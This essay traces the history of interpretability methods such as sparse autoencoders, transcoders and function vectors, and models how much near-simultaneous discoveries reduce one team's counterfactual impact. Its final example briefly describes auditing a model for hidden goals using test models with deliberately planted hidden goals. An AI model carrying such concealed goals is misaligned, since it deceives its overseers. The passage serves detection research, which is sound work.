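Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* gave dictionary learning a clearer purpose. Yun and colleagues' paper had led to little follow-up in the previous 18 months or so, while the first report of sparse autoencoders on a language model's activations came three months after *Toy Models*. This comparison exaggerates the influence of *Toy Models*, because interest in language models was growing quickly over the same period, but it is the best evidence that the paper's statement of the problem mattered.

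Better tools are a weaker explanation. Cunningham and colleagues studied two sizes of Pythia, a set of language models that EleutherAI released in 2023 for this kind of research, so they didn't have to train their own. But BERT and GPT-2 were already public in 2021, and Sharkey's team and Anthropic both trained their own small models. Both 2023 papers used text from the Pile, a large public collection EleutherAI had assembled by 2020, but other collections would probably have worked too. Open models and data made the research cheaper, which matters more to a group with little money than to a company.

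In May 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI showed that GPT-4 could automate labelling by describing what a neuron responds to. Before that, somebody had to read examples for every feature, so the Conjecture team had labelled only a small sample. With automated labelling, Cunningham and colleagues could score 150 features for each method they compared. The Conjecture team had chosen sparse autoencoders months earlier, so automated labelling could only help show that they worked. It may also have increased demand for sparse autoencoders. Anthropic pointed out that automated labelling would still need a solution to superposition, because a neuron with several unrelated meanings has no good short description.

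OpenAI's tool also had some connection to Anthropic's work. Jeff Wu and Dan Mossing, who co-wrote it, had replicated some of the toy-model experiments before Anthropic published them. They later advised Cunningham and colleagues on their experiments.

The number of researchers had also grown. Besides Sharkey and his co-authors, Anthropic's May 2023 list includes groups that had looked for superposition with sparse probes, tried to train models whose neurons each had a single meaning, compiled programs into transformers, and extended the toy models. Several were responding directly to *Toy Models of Superposition*. This makes it harder to treat a crowded field and valuable earlier work as rival explanations, because the earlier work helped attract the researchers.

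Training programmes also helped make these results ripe. Cunningham credited MATS with a great deal of help, and Dunefsky and Chlenski developed their version of transcoders there. These programmes gave newcomers funding and a mentor, so they could start on a current problem within weeks. They also spread the ideas of a few people. Sharkey supervised the September 2023 project, and Neel Nanda took part in both the autoencoder and the transcoder work. Nanda had also co-written Anthropic's 2021 paper on transformer circuits and given detailed feedback on *Toy Models of Superposition*. Teams with different affiliations could therefore have similar views of what to try next, even if they never spoke to each other.

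### Which results needed which

For sparse autoencoders and transcoders, the main dependencies were:

- The December 2022 report needed a reason to look for hidden features, which *Toy Models of Superposition* supplied, and a type of autoencoder that was more than ten years old.
- Cunningham and colleagues' paper needed the December report. Pythia, the Pile and automated labelling made it easier to produce.
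- Bricken and colleagues' paper needed *Toy Models of Superposition* and the older work on sparse coding. The December report may have helped the team settle on autoencoders sooner.
- The first transcoders needed a reliable way to train sparse autoencoders, which the October 2023 paper and its replication provided.
- Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda needed the earlier transcoder proposals, along with the approach to tracing connections that Anthropic had described in 2021.

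Transcoders also have a more direct link to the 2022 paper. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that a network in superposition behaves like a noisy simulation of a larger, sparser one. Their working definition of a feature was a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. Marks and Mueller justified their "MLP stretcher" with almost the same reasoning.

Activation patching fits this pattern less well. Only one of the two teams that published in April 2020 started from causal mediation analysis, so a shared theory cannot explain why they finished at the same time.

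### Could someone else have supplied the upstream work?

A result can be necessary for later work without affecting when that work appears. Nobody could have built these autoencoders without some form of sparse coding, but sparse coding was more than 25 years old by 2022. If Olshausen and Field had published ten years later, the autoencoder papers might still have appeared in 2023. Researchers in image processing and statistics also needed similar methods and would probably have developed them in the meantime. The prerequisite that arrives last does the most to speed up later work, and here that was probably Anthropic's statement of the problem.

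The experiments in *Toy Models of Superposition* were not hard to reproduce. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI all replicated parts of the paper from an early draft, writing their own code. The OpenAI researchers found the results "surprisingly easy to replicate". Tom McGrath at DeepMind also solved the smallest case exactly and found an arrangement of features that the original team had missed.

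Redwood went further. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, published their own theory in October, a month after Anthropic's paper. They measured how much of a dimension each feature gets, which they called its capacity:

capacity of feature i = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Take three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each has a product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others, so its capacity is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions available.

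A network can then divide its capacity among features. A feature gets more capacity as long as this lowers the loss by more than using that capacity elsewhere would. The most important features get a whole dimension, the least important get nothing, and those in between share dimensions. In Redwood's model, sharing happens only if the features' kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. High kurtosis means that much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values, as happens when the feature is usually inactive.

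Redwood's analysis differed substantially from Anthropic's. Anthropic's basic model compressed features and recovered them, while Redwood's used a few neurons to imitate a computation that would normally take more. Redwood's researchers clearly had the ability to produce a mathematical account of superposition even if Anthropic had published nothing, but it is less clear that they would have started. Kshitij Sachan, a co-author, wrote that Anthropic's work had inspired theirs, and Anthropic had discussed its preliminary results with them before publication. Scherlis and colleagues also describe their paper as building on Anthropic's. The paper is therefore only weak evidence that anyone else was about to pose the question.

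Other groups may have been closer to these results than the published record shows. Someone working independently on superposition in the summer of 2022 would have had little reason to publish a similar paper that autumn. Researchers also moved between organisations. Adam Jermyn was at the Flatiron Institute in New York when he co-wrote the Redwood paper, and by May 2023 he was at Anthropic.

Without *Toy Models of Superposition*, the most plausible source of the 2023 method would have been Olshausen's group at Berkeley, which had already applied dictionary learning to word vectors and then to BERT. Bricken was also visiting the group in late 2022. Someone there could have arrived at something close to the 2023 method by replacing the slow search for coefficients with an encoder, as Subramanian and colleagues had done for word vectors in 2017, and trying a larger dictionary.

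However, the group had been in this position since March 2021, and 18 months later nobody had taken the remaining steps in public. Interest in language models was growing fast, so someone would probably have taken them in the next 18 months. It therefore seems a reasonable guess that sparse autoencoders would have arrived six months to a year later without Anthropic's 2022 paper. That is longer than Sharkey's guess of at most four months for the December report. The estimate could be much too high if Olah, who had proposed superposition in 2020, or one of the researchers who read the early draft would soon have made the same case elsewhere.

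## How common are near-ties in interpretability, and which results had none?

We can't estimate how often near-ties happen from the cases of sparse autoencoders, activation patching and transcoders, because people remember coincidences and rarely remark on a result that only one group reached. Nobody seems to have made a fair estimate, which would mean choosing results without regard to overlap, such as every interpretability paper at one conference, and checking whether another group reached each one at about the same time.

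Other cases are easier to find through acknowledgements. In three episodes between October 2023 and December 2024, researchers said in a paper or a forum discussion that another group had been doing similar work. Because this method finds only near-ties, it can't show how common they are, but it does give some idea of which results attract a second team.

### Function vectors and task vectors, October 2023

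Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model may answer "Yellow". In October 2023, two groups reported that models compress such examples into a single vector that represents the task.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, ran a model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum", and saved the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer. They gave the model a new query with no examples and patched in the saved activation. Across 18 tasks, the model kept about 80–90% of the accuracy it had with the examples in the prompt. Without the patch, its accuracy was 10–20%.

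Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with almost the same experiment. They averaged the final token's activation over many prompts for one task, then added the average to the model's activations on a new query. To find which attention heads carried the task, they then patched each head's average output into prompts with shuffled example answers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they summed the average outputs of the ten most influential heads and called the result a function vector. Adding it to prompts without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, while their first method reached only 9.5%.

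Todd and colleagues say that Hendel and colleagues "independently observed" a "cousin" of their finding in concurrent work. Hendel and colleagues instead name a paper by Merullo and others as concurrent work on a similar phenomenon. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) and *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) add the in-context vectors of Liu and others to the concurrent work. The discovery therefore had two, three or four versions, depending on whose list we use.

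Experiments in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) suggest that the two October methods extract similar task representations, although the researchers could not get function vectors to work in Google's Gemma 3 models on prompts without examples.

### Better sparse autoencoders, spring 2024

The L1 penalty makes a sparse autoencoder's coefficients too small, a problem known as shrinkage. Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey drew attention to it in early 2024 and proposed rescaling each feature after training. By June, researchers had published at least five other alternatives to the usual method. Two replaced the L1 penalty with a different function of the coefficients, and three changed the last step of the encoder.

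Two of the new encoders appeared on the same forum two days apart. Glen Taggart's *ProLU* (2024) came out on 23 April, and Google DeepMind's method, described in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), followed on 25 April.

If a feature's weighted sum is 3 and its bias is −1, an ordinary encoder adds them and gives the feature a coefficient of 2. Taggart's encoder uses the bias only to decide whether the feature is active. Since 3 − 1 is positive, the feature is active and keeps its full value of 3. A sum of 0.8 would give zero with either encoder. The DeepMind design also separates whether a feature is active from how strongly, and it applies the L1 penalty only to the first.

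Rajamanoharan and colleagues thank Taggart for finding "in parallel work" that a similar method helped, a result that gave them more confidence in their own. They also note that Taggart used a different loss and did not fix the problems of the L1 penalty.

An OpenAI researcher commented under Taggart's post that they had been doing "very similar things concurrently" but had taken a slightly different route. Leo Gao of OpenAI left a similar comment under the DeepMind post. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which describes an encoder that keeps the *k* largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. If the coefficients are 3, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1 and *k* is 2, only the 3 and the 1.2 are kept. This removes the need for an L1 penalty and so avoids the shrinkage the penalty causes. Gao and colleagues credit the idea to a 2013 paper on k-sparse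 autoencoders.

Taggart's post was both a near-tie with DeepMind and a rediscovery of work from 2014. A reader commented that his own paper from that year had introduced the same activation function. Taggart had not seen the paper. He added a citation and concluded that the new parts of his work were a separate threshold for each feature and a way to learn the thresholds.

The methods were fairly good substitutes for one another. Gao and colleagues compared several and found that all improved on the standard autoencoder and that their own performed best overall. Anthropic tried the DeepMind and OpenAI versions that June and found that both brought large improvements and differed little from each other.

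### Matryoshka autoencoders, December 2024

Larger dictionaries create another problem, feature absorption, which David Chanin and others described and named in September 2024. A small autoencoder might have a feature for female names, and a larger one might also learn a feature for "Lily". Because "Lily" is always a female name, the larger autoencoder can activate one fewer feature by including the general meaning in the "Lily" feature. The general feature then responds to female names except Lily, so a researcher who looks only at its activity would misjudge which names the model represents as female.

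Noa Nabeshima's *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposed training one dictionary as several nested dictionaries, like Russian dolls. About a week later, Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda published the same idea under the same name in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (2024). In their version, the first 2,304 features have to rebuild the input on their own, then the first 4,608, and so on up to all 36,864. The loss adds up the errors at every size. If "Lily" has its own feature only in one of the larger dictionaries, the smallest dictionary has to rebuild the input without it, so a more general feature in the smallest dictionary has to respond to "Lily" as well.

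The experiments differed more than the idea. Nabeshima chose the sizes of the nested dictionaries at random during training and tested them on a four-layer model trained on children's stories. Bussmann's team used five fixed sizes and tested them on Gemma-2-2B, a much larger Google model. On a test involving the first letters of words, the team measured an absorption rate of about 0.03, compared with about 0.29 for large standard autoencoders.

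Bussmann and his co-authors say they worked "independently and in parallel". Both teams took the shared name from Matryoshka representation learning, a 2022 method they both cite, so it doesn't count against this claim the way a shared name did for the second team to publish on transcoders. Both also cite Chanin's work on absorption, and within about three months of that problem becoming public, both had applied the older method to it.

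| Result | When the versions appeared | How the researchers described the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Task vectors and function vectors | Both in October 2023 | Todd and colleagues: "independently observed" |
| ProLU and gated autoencoders | 23 and 25 April 2024 | Rajamanoharan and colleagues: "parallel work" |
| Autoencoders that keep the *k* largest coefficients | June 2024 | OpenAI researchers said in April that they were working on similar ideas |
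| Matryoshka autoencoders | About a week apart in December 2024 | Bussmann's team: "independently and in parallel" |

### Results with no known twin

Induction heads are probably the best candidate for a result with no near-tie. When a text contains "Aunt Sally", an early attention head marks "Sally" as the token that follows "Aunt". If "Aunt" appears again, a later head, the induction head, finds that mark and copies "Sally". Anthropic described this mechanism in 2021, and in 2022 argued that it was a major source of in-context learning.

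Both October 2023 teams studied in-context learning, and both cite only Anthropic's work when they discuss induction heads. No independent discovery of induction heads seems to have come to light since. This is fairly weak evidence that there was none, because papers can fail to cite an earlier discovery for years, as happened with activation patching. We also can't infer much from it about what would have happened without Anthropic, because other researchers had no reason to keep looking for a mechanism that Anthropic had already explained.

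It is hard to say whether the account of how small networks learn modular addition had a near-tie, though at first it appears to have had none. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. A network can solve it by turning numbers into angles and adding them. On the clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150, which add up to 420. Subtracting a full turn leaves 60 degrees, which is the position of 2. Neel Nanda and his co-authors found a version of this method inside a small transformer and published it in January 2023.

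In the same month, the physicist Andrey Gromov published exact formulas, also built from periodic waves, for the weights of a simpler network that does modular arithmetic. Nanda had posted an early account the previous August, so Gromov could have seen it. Nanda's team reverse-engineered a trained transformer, whereas Gromov derived a solution and compared it with what training produced. The two results are a near-tie if the discovery is that networks do modular arithmetic with waves, but only Nanda's team showed in detail how a transformer does it.

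### What a count would miss

A team that is beaten to publication may drop its project and leave no record of it. This could easily have happened in the Matryoshka case. A commenter on Nabeshima's post, apparently Bussmann, wrote that he would publish something very similar the following week, and offered to collaborate or at least avoid duplicating work. His team had nearly finished, so both versions exist. If Nabeshima had published three months earlier, Bussmann might have chosen a different project or presented his work as an extension of Nabeshima's.

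This also makes the recorded gaps too short. Suppose ten discoveries each have a second team that would finish after the first, one month later in one case, two months later in another, and so on up to ten. The average gap is 5.5 months. If every team with more than three months of work left gives up when it hears the news, only three of the ten near-ties appear in print, and their average gap is two months. A historian would find too few multiples and underestimate the usual gap between rivals.

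Failed attempts are even harder to find. In a comment on the DeepMind post, a reader named Charlie Steiner mentioned having tried something similar without getting clearly better results. Anyone counting attempts would have missed this one without that comment.

Laboratories may also have unpublished versions. OpenAI was working on autoencoders by April 2024, but outsiders could read about this work only in its researchers' comments on other people's posts. In March, Anthropic had said that changes to its training method had made several of its earlier improvements unnecessary, and that it would publish the changes after more checks. Those changes may have had little in common with the April methods.

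Another partial case involves features that need more than one dimension. In July 2024, Chris Olah wrote in Anthropic's monthly notes that the team had promised an appendix on such features in *Toy Models of Superposition* but never published it. He returned to the subject after Joshua Engels and others found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The appendix would have extended a definition, while Engels's team had evidence from real models, so this was at most a partial case of simultaneous discovery. Still, it shows that a laboratory can leave an idea unpublished for almost two years, until outside work prompts it to return to the subject.

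Lost teams and unpublished work make simultaneous discoveries look rarer than they are, but counting small variations as the same discovery makes them look more common. If the discovery in spring 2024 was "a better way to train sparse autoencoders", at least six versions appeared within about half a year. If it was "an encoder that decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly", Taggart and DeepMind both made it. If the loss function also has to match, there was no near-tie. DeepMind's experiments support a fairly narrow description, because correcting only the shrinkage in a standard autoencoder gave a small part of the full method's improvement.

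Joint publication can also hide a simultaneous discovery. Nabeshima and Bussmann combined two independent projects in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), and tossed a coin to decide whose name came first. Someone counting discoveries from the proceedings of ICML, the leading machine learning conference where the paper appeared, would find only one.

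### Which results attract twins

In all three episodes, the problem was public before either team published a solution. In-context learning had been a well-known puzzle since 2020, and researchers had described shrinkage and feature absorption only months before several people fixed them. The solutions also drew on published methods, including activation patching, older activation functions and nested representations. Improvements to a popular method may be especially likely to be discovered by several teams at once, because everyone who uses the method runs into the same faults and can test a fix with existing code.

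The resources a study needs probably matter too. Taggart and Nabeshima each produced a version as a sole author, so a rival did not need a large team or a private model. Fewer groups can repeat a study that trains tens of millions of features on a commercial model, and those that can may not publish. The lack of a known near-tie for such a study would therefore be hard to interpret.

Induction heads fit this pattern only in part. In-context learning was already a publicly known puzzle, but researchers had no standard way to take attention heads apart and see how they worked together. Anthropic had to develop much of that approach before it could describe the mechanism. Simultaneous discovery may be less likely when the same team has to work out both the question and the tools, though one example can't establish this.

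The sample also comes from a small social circle. Nanda co-wrote the DeepMind paper and one of the Matryoshka reports, while Nabeshima wrote the other and had given Taggart feedback on *ProLU*. OpenAI's researchers thank Nanda, Nabeshima and Taggart for discussions. People in this group read the same forum, so they were likely to choose similar problems. They also post early and comment on one another's work, which makes their near-ties unusually easy to find. Near-ties may be just as common among researchers who publish only finished papers, but fewer of those researchers would mention them in a comment.

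## How much should a near-tie lower an estimate of impact?

To estimate impact from a near-tie, we need a model of how long the other teams would have taken. Many people take a near-tie to mean that neither team made much difference. *Researchers aren't the story*, an essay on credit in psychology, gives the usual reasoning, which is that simultaneous discoveries suggest a phenomenon was "in the air" and somebody would have found it sooner or later. This reasoning doesn't specify the delay, which could be a week or twenty years.

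### One team's expected speed-up

The simplest model treats discovery as luck. Suppose *n* separate teams are looking for the same result, and each has the same small chance of finding it on any given day, however long it has already been looking. If each team makes discoveries at a rate of *r* per month, a team working alone needs 1/r months on average. The rates of separate teams add up, so *n* teams need an average of 1/(nr) months for the first discovery. Without one of them, the others would need 1/((n − 1)r). The difference is one team's expected speed-up:

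1/((n − 1)r) − 1/(nr) = 1/(n(n − 1)r).

For example, if one team alone needs 12 months on average, two teams need 6 and three need 4. On average, a team in a race of two therefore speeds up the discovery by 12 − 6 = 6 months, a team in a race of three by 6 − 4 = 2 months, and a team in a race of ten by about four days.

We can get the same answer from each team's chance of winning, which is one in three in a race of three. If a team wins, the other two would have needed 6 more months on average, because in this model their earlier searching has brought them no closer. If it loses, it has no effect on the date of the result. On average, each team therefore brings the result forward by a third of 6 months, or 2 months.

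Adding up the rates assumes that teams do not slow one another down. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), an economic model of AI's effect on research, also gives each firm a rate of discovery that is constant over time, but that rate falls as more firms join. If the total rate grew only with the square root of the number of teams, two teams would need 12/√2 ≈ 8.5 months on average, and the expected speed-up in a race of two would be 3.5 months instead of 6.

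The assumption that searching brings a team no closer to success matters more. Most projects involve a lot of predictable work, such as writing code and running experiments. Suppose each team is equally likely to take any length of time between 10 and 14 months. The average is still 12 months, but the faster of two teams now finishes after 11 months and 10 days on average, so the expected speed-up is only 20 days. Near-ties also become normal, since the average gap between the two teams is 40 days, compared with 12 months when everything depends on luck.

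### What the gap shows afterwards

The formula forecasts impact before anyone knows who will finish first. Once the results are out, the publication dates give a more direct estimate. Suppose one team publishes on 1 March and another on 1 April. If the April team would have published then anyway, removing the March team would have delayed the result by at most a month. The delay could be shorter, because a third team that would have finished in mid-March may have given up when it saw the first paper. The April team did not bring the result forward.

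The forecast and the later estimate can differ a lot without either being wrong. Under the luck model, each team in a race of two has an expected speed-up of 6 months. If they finish a month apart, the first team's actual speed-up is at most a month and the second team's is zero, but the same two teams could easily have finished a year apart.

The later estimate is accurate only if the second team's date would have stayed the same, which is usually impossible to check. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies a field where that assumption is unusually safe. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and most journals require them to upload each structure to a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. Each structure stays secret until roughly the day the paper comes out, usually two to six months after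 the upload. Hill and Stein looked for cases where a second team uploaded a structure of the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public. The second team had finished without seeing its rival's result, so it would very probably have published without the rival too.

They found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. In one, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University worked out the structure of the same enzyme joined to its partner protein. Leiden collected its data seven months before Irvine did, but Irvine uploaded its structure a week before Leiden. Irvine's structure became public in June 2013, and Leiden's followed 63 days later, in August. Going by these dates, Irvine brought the public result forward by about two months, but nearly all of that lead arose after both teams had finished.

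Citations are a poor measure of how much sooner a result arrived, partly because they also depend on reputation. Across all the races, the losing teams' papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners' papers, or about 44% of each pair's total. When a well-known laboratory beat a relatively unknown one, it received 65% of the citations, but when the unknown laboratory won, it received only 46%.

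A team that has not finished when its rival publishes may change its plans. Hill and Stein found that teams beaten after collecting their data but before uploading a protein structure took 1.4 years longer between those two steps than teams beaten after uploading. The teams beaten before uploading also tended to add more structures and write more about what the protein does. Slow teams are more likely to be unfinished when a rival publishes, which may explain part of the delay. But if losing the race makes a team slow down, the gap between the papers overstates how much the winner sped up the discovery.

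Competition can also shorten the gap between two discoveries, so that the gap understates the first team's impact. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely they were to lose a race between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average answer was 27%, but the true figure was about 3%. Researchers who overestimate the risk this much probably hurry. Suppose one team published in March and a second finished in April, but the second would have taken until August if it hadn't feared a rival. Without the first team, the result would have come five months later, not one.

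Some teams avoid the race by talking to each other. *Shunning the scoop* (Lynggaard, Littlefair and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers collecting animal DNA from the air found that another group was doing nearly the same thing. When groups in this position coordinate their papers, the gap between publication dates reflects their agreement rather than how far apart they would have finished. Hill and Stein excluded races that ended less than two weeks apart, including papers that a journal had published as a pair, because it was unclear who had won.

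Teams that share information are also less useful as substitutes for each other, because they can fail for the same reason. The formula assumes that their failures are independent. If two teams use the same method, and there is a 50% chance that it cannot work, then half the time both will fail and having a second team will not help.

### What a near-tie implies about the field

A near-tie is also evidence about how many capable teams are working on similar problems, so it should change our forecasts. Under the luck model, if two teams each need 12 months on average, the loser finishes within 19 days of the winner only about 5% of the time, and a gap that small is more likely when there are many teams.

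Suppose we start out thinking that a winning team is equally likely to have had one rival or six. With one rival, the result would have come 12 months later on average without the winner. With six, it would have come 2 months later. Our forecast for a winning team is therefore (12 + 2)/2 = 7 months. We then observe a gap of 19 days, which is about 4.6 times as likely with six rivals as with one. The probability of a crowded field rises from 50% to 82%, and the forecast for the winner of another race like this one becomes

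0.18 × 12 + 0.82 × 2 = 3.8 months.

The near-tie cuts the forecast almost in half but leaves it well above 19 days. If we had known from the start how many rivals there were, the near-tie would not have changed the forecast at all. The size of the change depends on how much the number of people who could solve a problem varies from one problem to another, which researchers have studied outside AI.

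Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, the summaries of his earlier papers, gives luck the largest role. Simonton, a psychologist, took lists of historical multiples and counted how many people had made each discovery. He found that the counts fitted a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many people each have a small, independent chance of success. If the average is one discoverer for each possible discovery, for example, the distribution gives:

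| Number of discoverers | Share of possible discoveries |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 18% |
| Three or more | 8% |

Only 63% of the possible discoveries happen, and more than half of those have a single discoverer. Multiples can therefore be fairly common even if many discoveries are far from inevitable. In a 1979 paper, Simonton also tested three explanations against 579 multiples and the careers of 789 scientists and inventors. Luck did best, then the spirit of the times, then individual genius.

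Simonton's models imply that more than a third of possible discoveries are never made. But no list can include discoveries that nobody made, so this figure depends entirely on the model. When he simulated several versions in 1986, they produced the same pattern of multiples but differed in how many discoveries were never made.

Simonton also considered whether communication changes the pattern. Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner had argued that news of a discovery discourages other people from making it. Simonton reanalysed the lists and found only a small effect in the opposite direction.

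Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, dispute the Poisson fit. They examined 264 cases from Merton, 1,434 from Simonton, 880 from the Protein Data Bank, and a new set drawn from citations. In all four datasets, discoveries with many discoverers were more common than a Poisson distribution predicts. Simonton may have missed this because most multiples on the historical lists have only two or three discoverers, so the rare large ones hardly affect the overall fit.

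We would expect an excess of large multiples if some problems attract many more capable people than others. In that case, a near-tie suggests that a problem was popular and should lower our forecast of impact for similar problems. Li and colleagues go further and conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, but their data do not show this because the data also leave out discoveries that nobody made.

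Another weakness of their new data set is that the papers it groups together need not be independent. It treats influential papers as versions of one discovery if they have the same most-cited reference and each drew later citations away from it. Li and colleagues count the 1953 papers on DNA by Watson and Crick and by Franklin and Gosling as a multiple, although Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data. A similar problem affected *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), which also used citations to search for multiples. Of the 64 papers it identified as simultaneous discoveries, 30 came from authors reporting the same finding in more than one paper.

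For more direct evidence, Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure how often researchers get beaten to a result. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already anticipated their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being anticipated over a whole project was about 2.5%, close to what Clancy found in other studies of academic papers.

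Clancy used this to estimate how long a missed discovery would remain unmade. If a project takes a year and the chance that someone else publishes the result is 2% to 3% each year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54% to 67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). If the annual chance is 10%, which Clancy thinks plausible for important ideas, the 20-year figure falls to 12%.

Important ideas seem to attract more rivals. The protein with the most uploads in one data set had almost 50 times as many as a typical one, and papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. A near-tie is therefore a reason to treat a result as work on a popular problem rather than as an average paper, which might not reappear for decades. Clancy thinks the discoveries hardest to replace are those whose importance becomes clear only later, because few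 people look for them.

Sometimes one community also fails to find what another already has. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians knew relatively little of each other's work. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact improved, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on similar problems.

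### When both teams build on the same work

So far the model has assumed that the teams share only the problem. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) attributes simultaneous discovery to a shared culture, which limits where people search and so leads them separately to the same discovery. The shared influence can also be a single paper, whose effect is easier to calculate.

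Suppose an upstream paper appears at month 0, and two teams that rely on it publish the same result at months 12 and 13. Without the upstream paper, someone else would have published its contents at month 18. The two teams would then have published at months 30 and 31.

- Removing the team that finished at month 12 delays the result from month 12 to month 13, or by 1 month.
- Removing the team that finished at month 13 causes no delay.
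- Removing the upstream paper delays the result from month 12 to month 30, or by 18 months.

The one-month gap cannot tell us that the upstream paper saved 18 months. If the upstream paper appears at time U and the two teams need *a* and *b* months after it, then the gap is

(U + b) − (U + a) = b − a.

The gap between the two later papers doesn't depend on when the upstream paper appeared or when a replacement would have appeared. Without the upstream paper, the delay would have been a week if another group had been about to publish the same work a week later, or five years if nobody else would have thought of it until then. In either case, the actual publication dates would be months 0, 12 and 13.

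A near-tie shows only that the last step was easy to replace, given the earlier work. It doesn't show that the earlier work deserves most of the credit, because that work may have been replaceable too. To find out, we need other evidence, such as whether anyone else had started to ask the same question.

Even the 18-month figure holds only if nobody could have reached the result by another route. If a team with a different background would have reached it at month 20 without the upstream paper, removing that paper would have delayed the result by 8 months.

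The effects of removing each contributor alone also do not sum to the effect of removing them all. Suppose the next team to reach the result would have finished at month 24. Removing both earlier teams would then delay the result by 12 months, although removing only the first would delay it by one month and removing only the second would not delay it at all. Dividing the 12 months between the two teams requires another rule, such as the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined.

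In the discussion under *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, the reader who thought no single team was critical also concluded that slowing research down would require stopping every team. In the example, that is true of the two teams that finished at months 12 and 13, but stopping the upstream paper alone would have delayed both by a year and a half.

### The 19 days in 2023

Applying these models to sparse autoencoders requires several assumptions, starting with what counts as the result. Here, the result is the finding that sparse autoencoders recover understandable features from language models. The two papers came out 19 days apart, but the Cunningham team had already posted its main claim on 17 July, 79 days before Anthropic's paper came out on 4 October.

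The date we give the result depends on what evidence we would have accepted. The July claim rested on automatic scores, and Anthropic's later test with shuffled weights made those scores less convincing. Someone who wanted evidence that the features affect the model's behaviour might date the result from the full paper in September.

Without Anthropic's paper, the result would have come no later if the Cunningham team had kept to its dates. This assumes that the team, which was in contact with Anthropic, was not hurrying because of it. A delay of several months seems plausible for the narrower finding that a large dictionary works reliably on MLP neurons. The Cunningham team already had a similar fix in mind but had much less computing power.

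If only the Cunningham paper from September had been missing, the main claim would still have become public on the same day, through the July posts. If the whole project had never happened and Anthropic had still published on 4 October, the delay would have been 79 days counted from the July claim, or 19 days counted from the September paper. Anthropic might have published later without a rival or the Cunningham team's comments, but it could also have published sooner without those comments to address.

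The estimate of the December 2022 report's impact depends most on whether we imagine removing only its publication or the work itself. If Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had done the same experiments but not published them, Sharkey could still have supervised a similar project, and the delay might have been short. If they had never done the work, the Cunningham project, which began as a replication of it, would probably not have started when it did. Anthropic would then have been the most likely team to get the result first, though perhaps after spending longer on alternatives. If the alternatives had added one to three months, the result would have come about three and a half to five and a half months after the July claim.

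| What we remove | Main assumption | Delay to the first public claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paper | The Cunningham team keeps its dates | None |
| The September paper alone | The July posts still appear | None |
| The whole Cunningham project | Anthropic still publishes on 4 October | 79 days |
| The December 2022 report and the work behind it | The Cunningham project does not start, and Anthropic takes one to three months longer | About 3.5 to 5.5 months |

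The last row is only a rough guess, and it partly overlaps with Sharkey's estimate of 0.1 to 4 months. If the total were 4 months, Anthropic would have lost only about six weeks without the report. The bottom of Sharkey's range would require both a quick substitute for the Cunningham project and very little delay at Anthropic.

The dates also affect how much the near-tie should lower the forecast for later races. In the earlier example, where a team had either one rival or six, a gap of 19 days lowered the forecast from 7 months to 3.8 months. A gap of 79 days would lower it only to 5.3 months. Both figures depend on the teams being independent, which they were not. If contact brought their publication dates closer together, the gap is weaker evidence of a crowded field, and the forecast should fall by less.

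### When a short delay matters

Even a correct estimate of how long one result would have been delayed does not show how much later work would have been delayed. A delay to one result delays later work only if that result is on the longest chain of steps that researchers have to do in order.

Suppose a team wants to check a commercial model for hidden goals. It needs four months to make its autoencoders reliable, then three months to train them on the model, and finally two months to run the checks. The last step also needs a set of test models with hidden goals that somebody has planted on purpose, and another group will have these ready at the end of month 9. The autoencoders will be ready after 4 + 3 = 7 months, so the project finishes after

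max(7, 9) + 2 = 11 months.

If the first step takes a month longer, the autoencoders are ready after 8 months, and the project still finishes after 11. If it takes three months longer, they are ready after 10 months and the project finishes after 12, only one month late. But if the test models were ready after 5 months, the autoencoders would be on the longest chain. The project would then take 9 months, and every day lost on the first step would delay the checks by a day.

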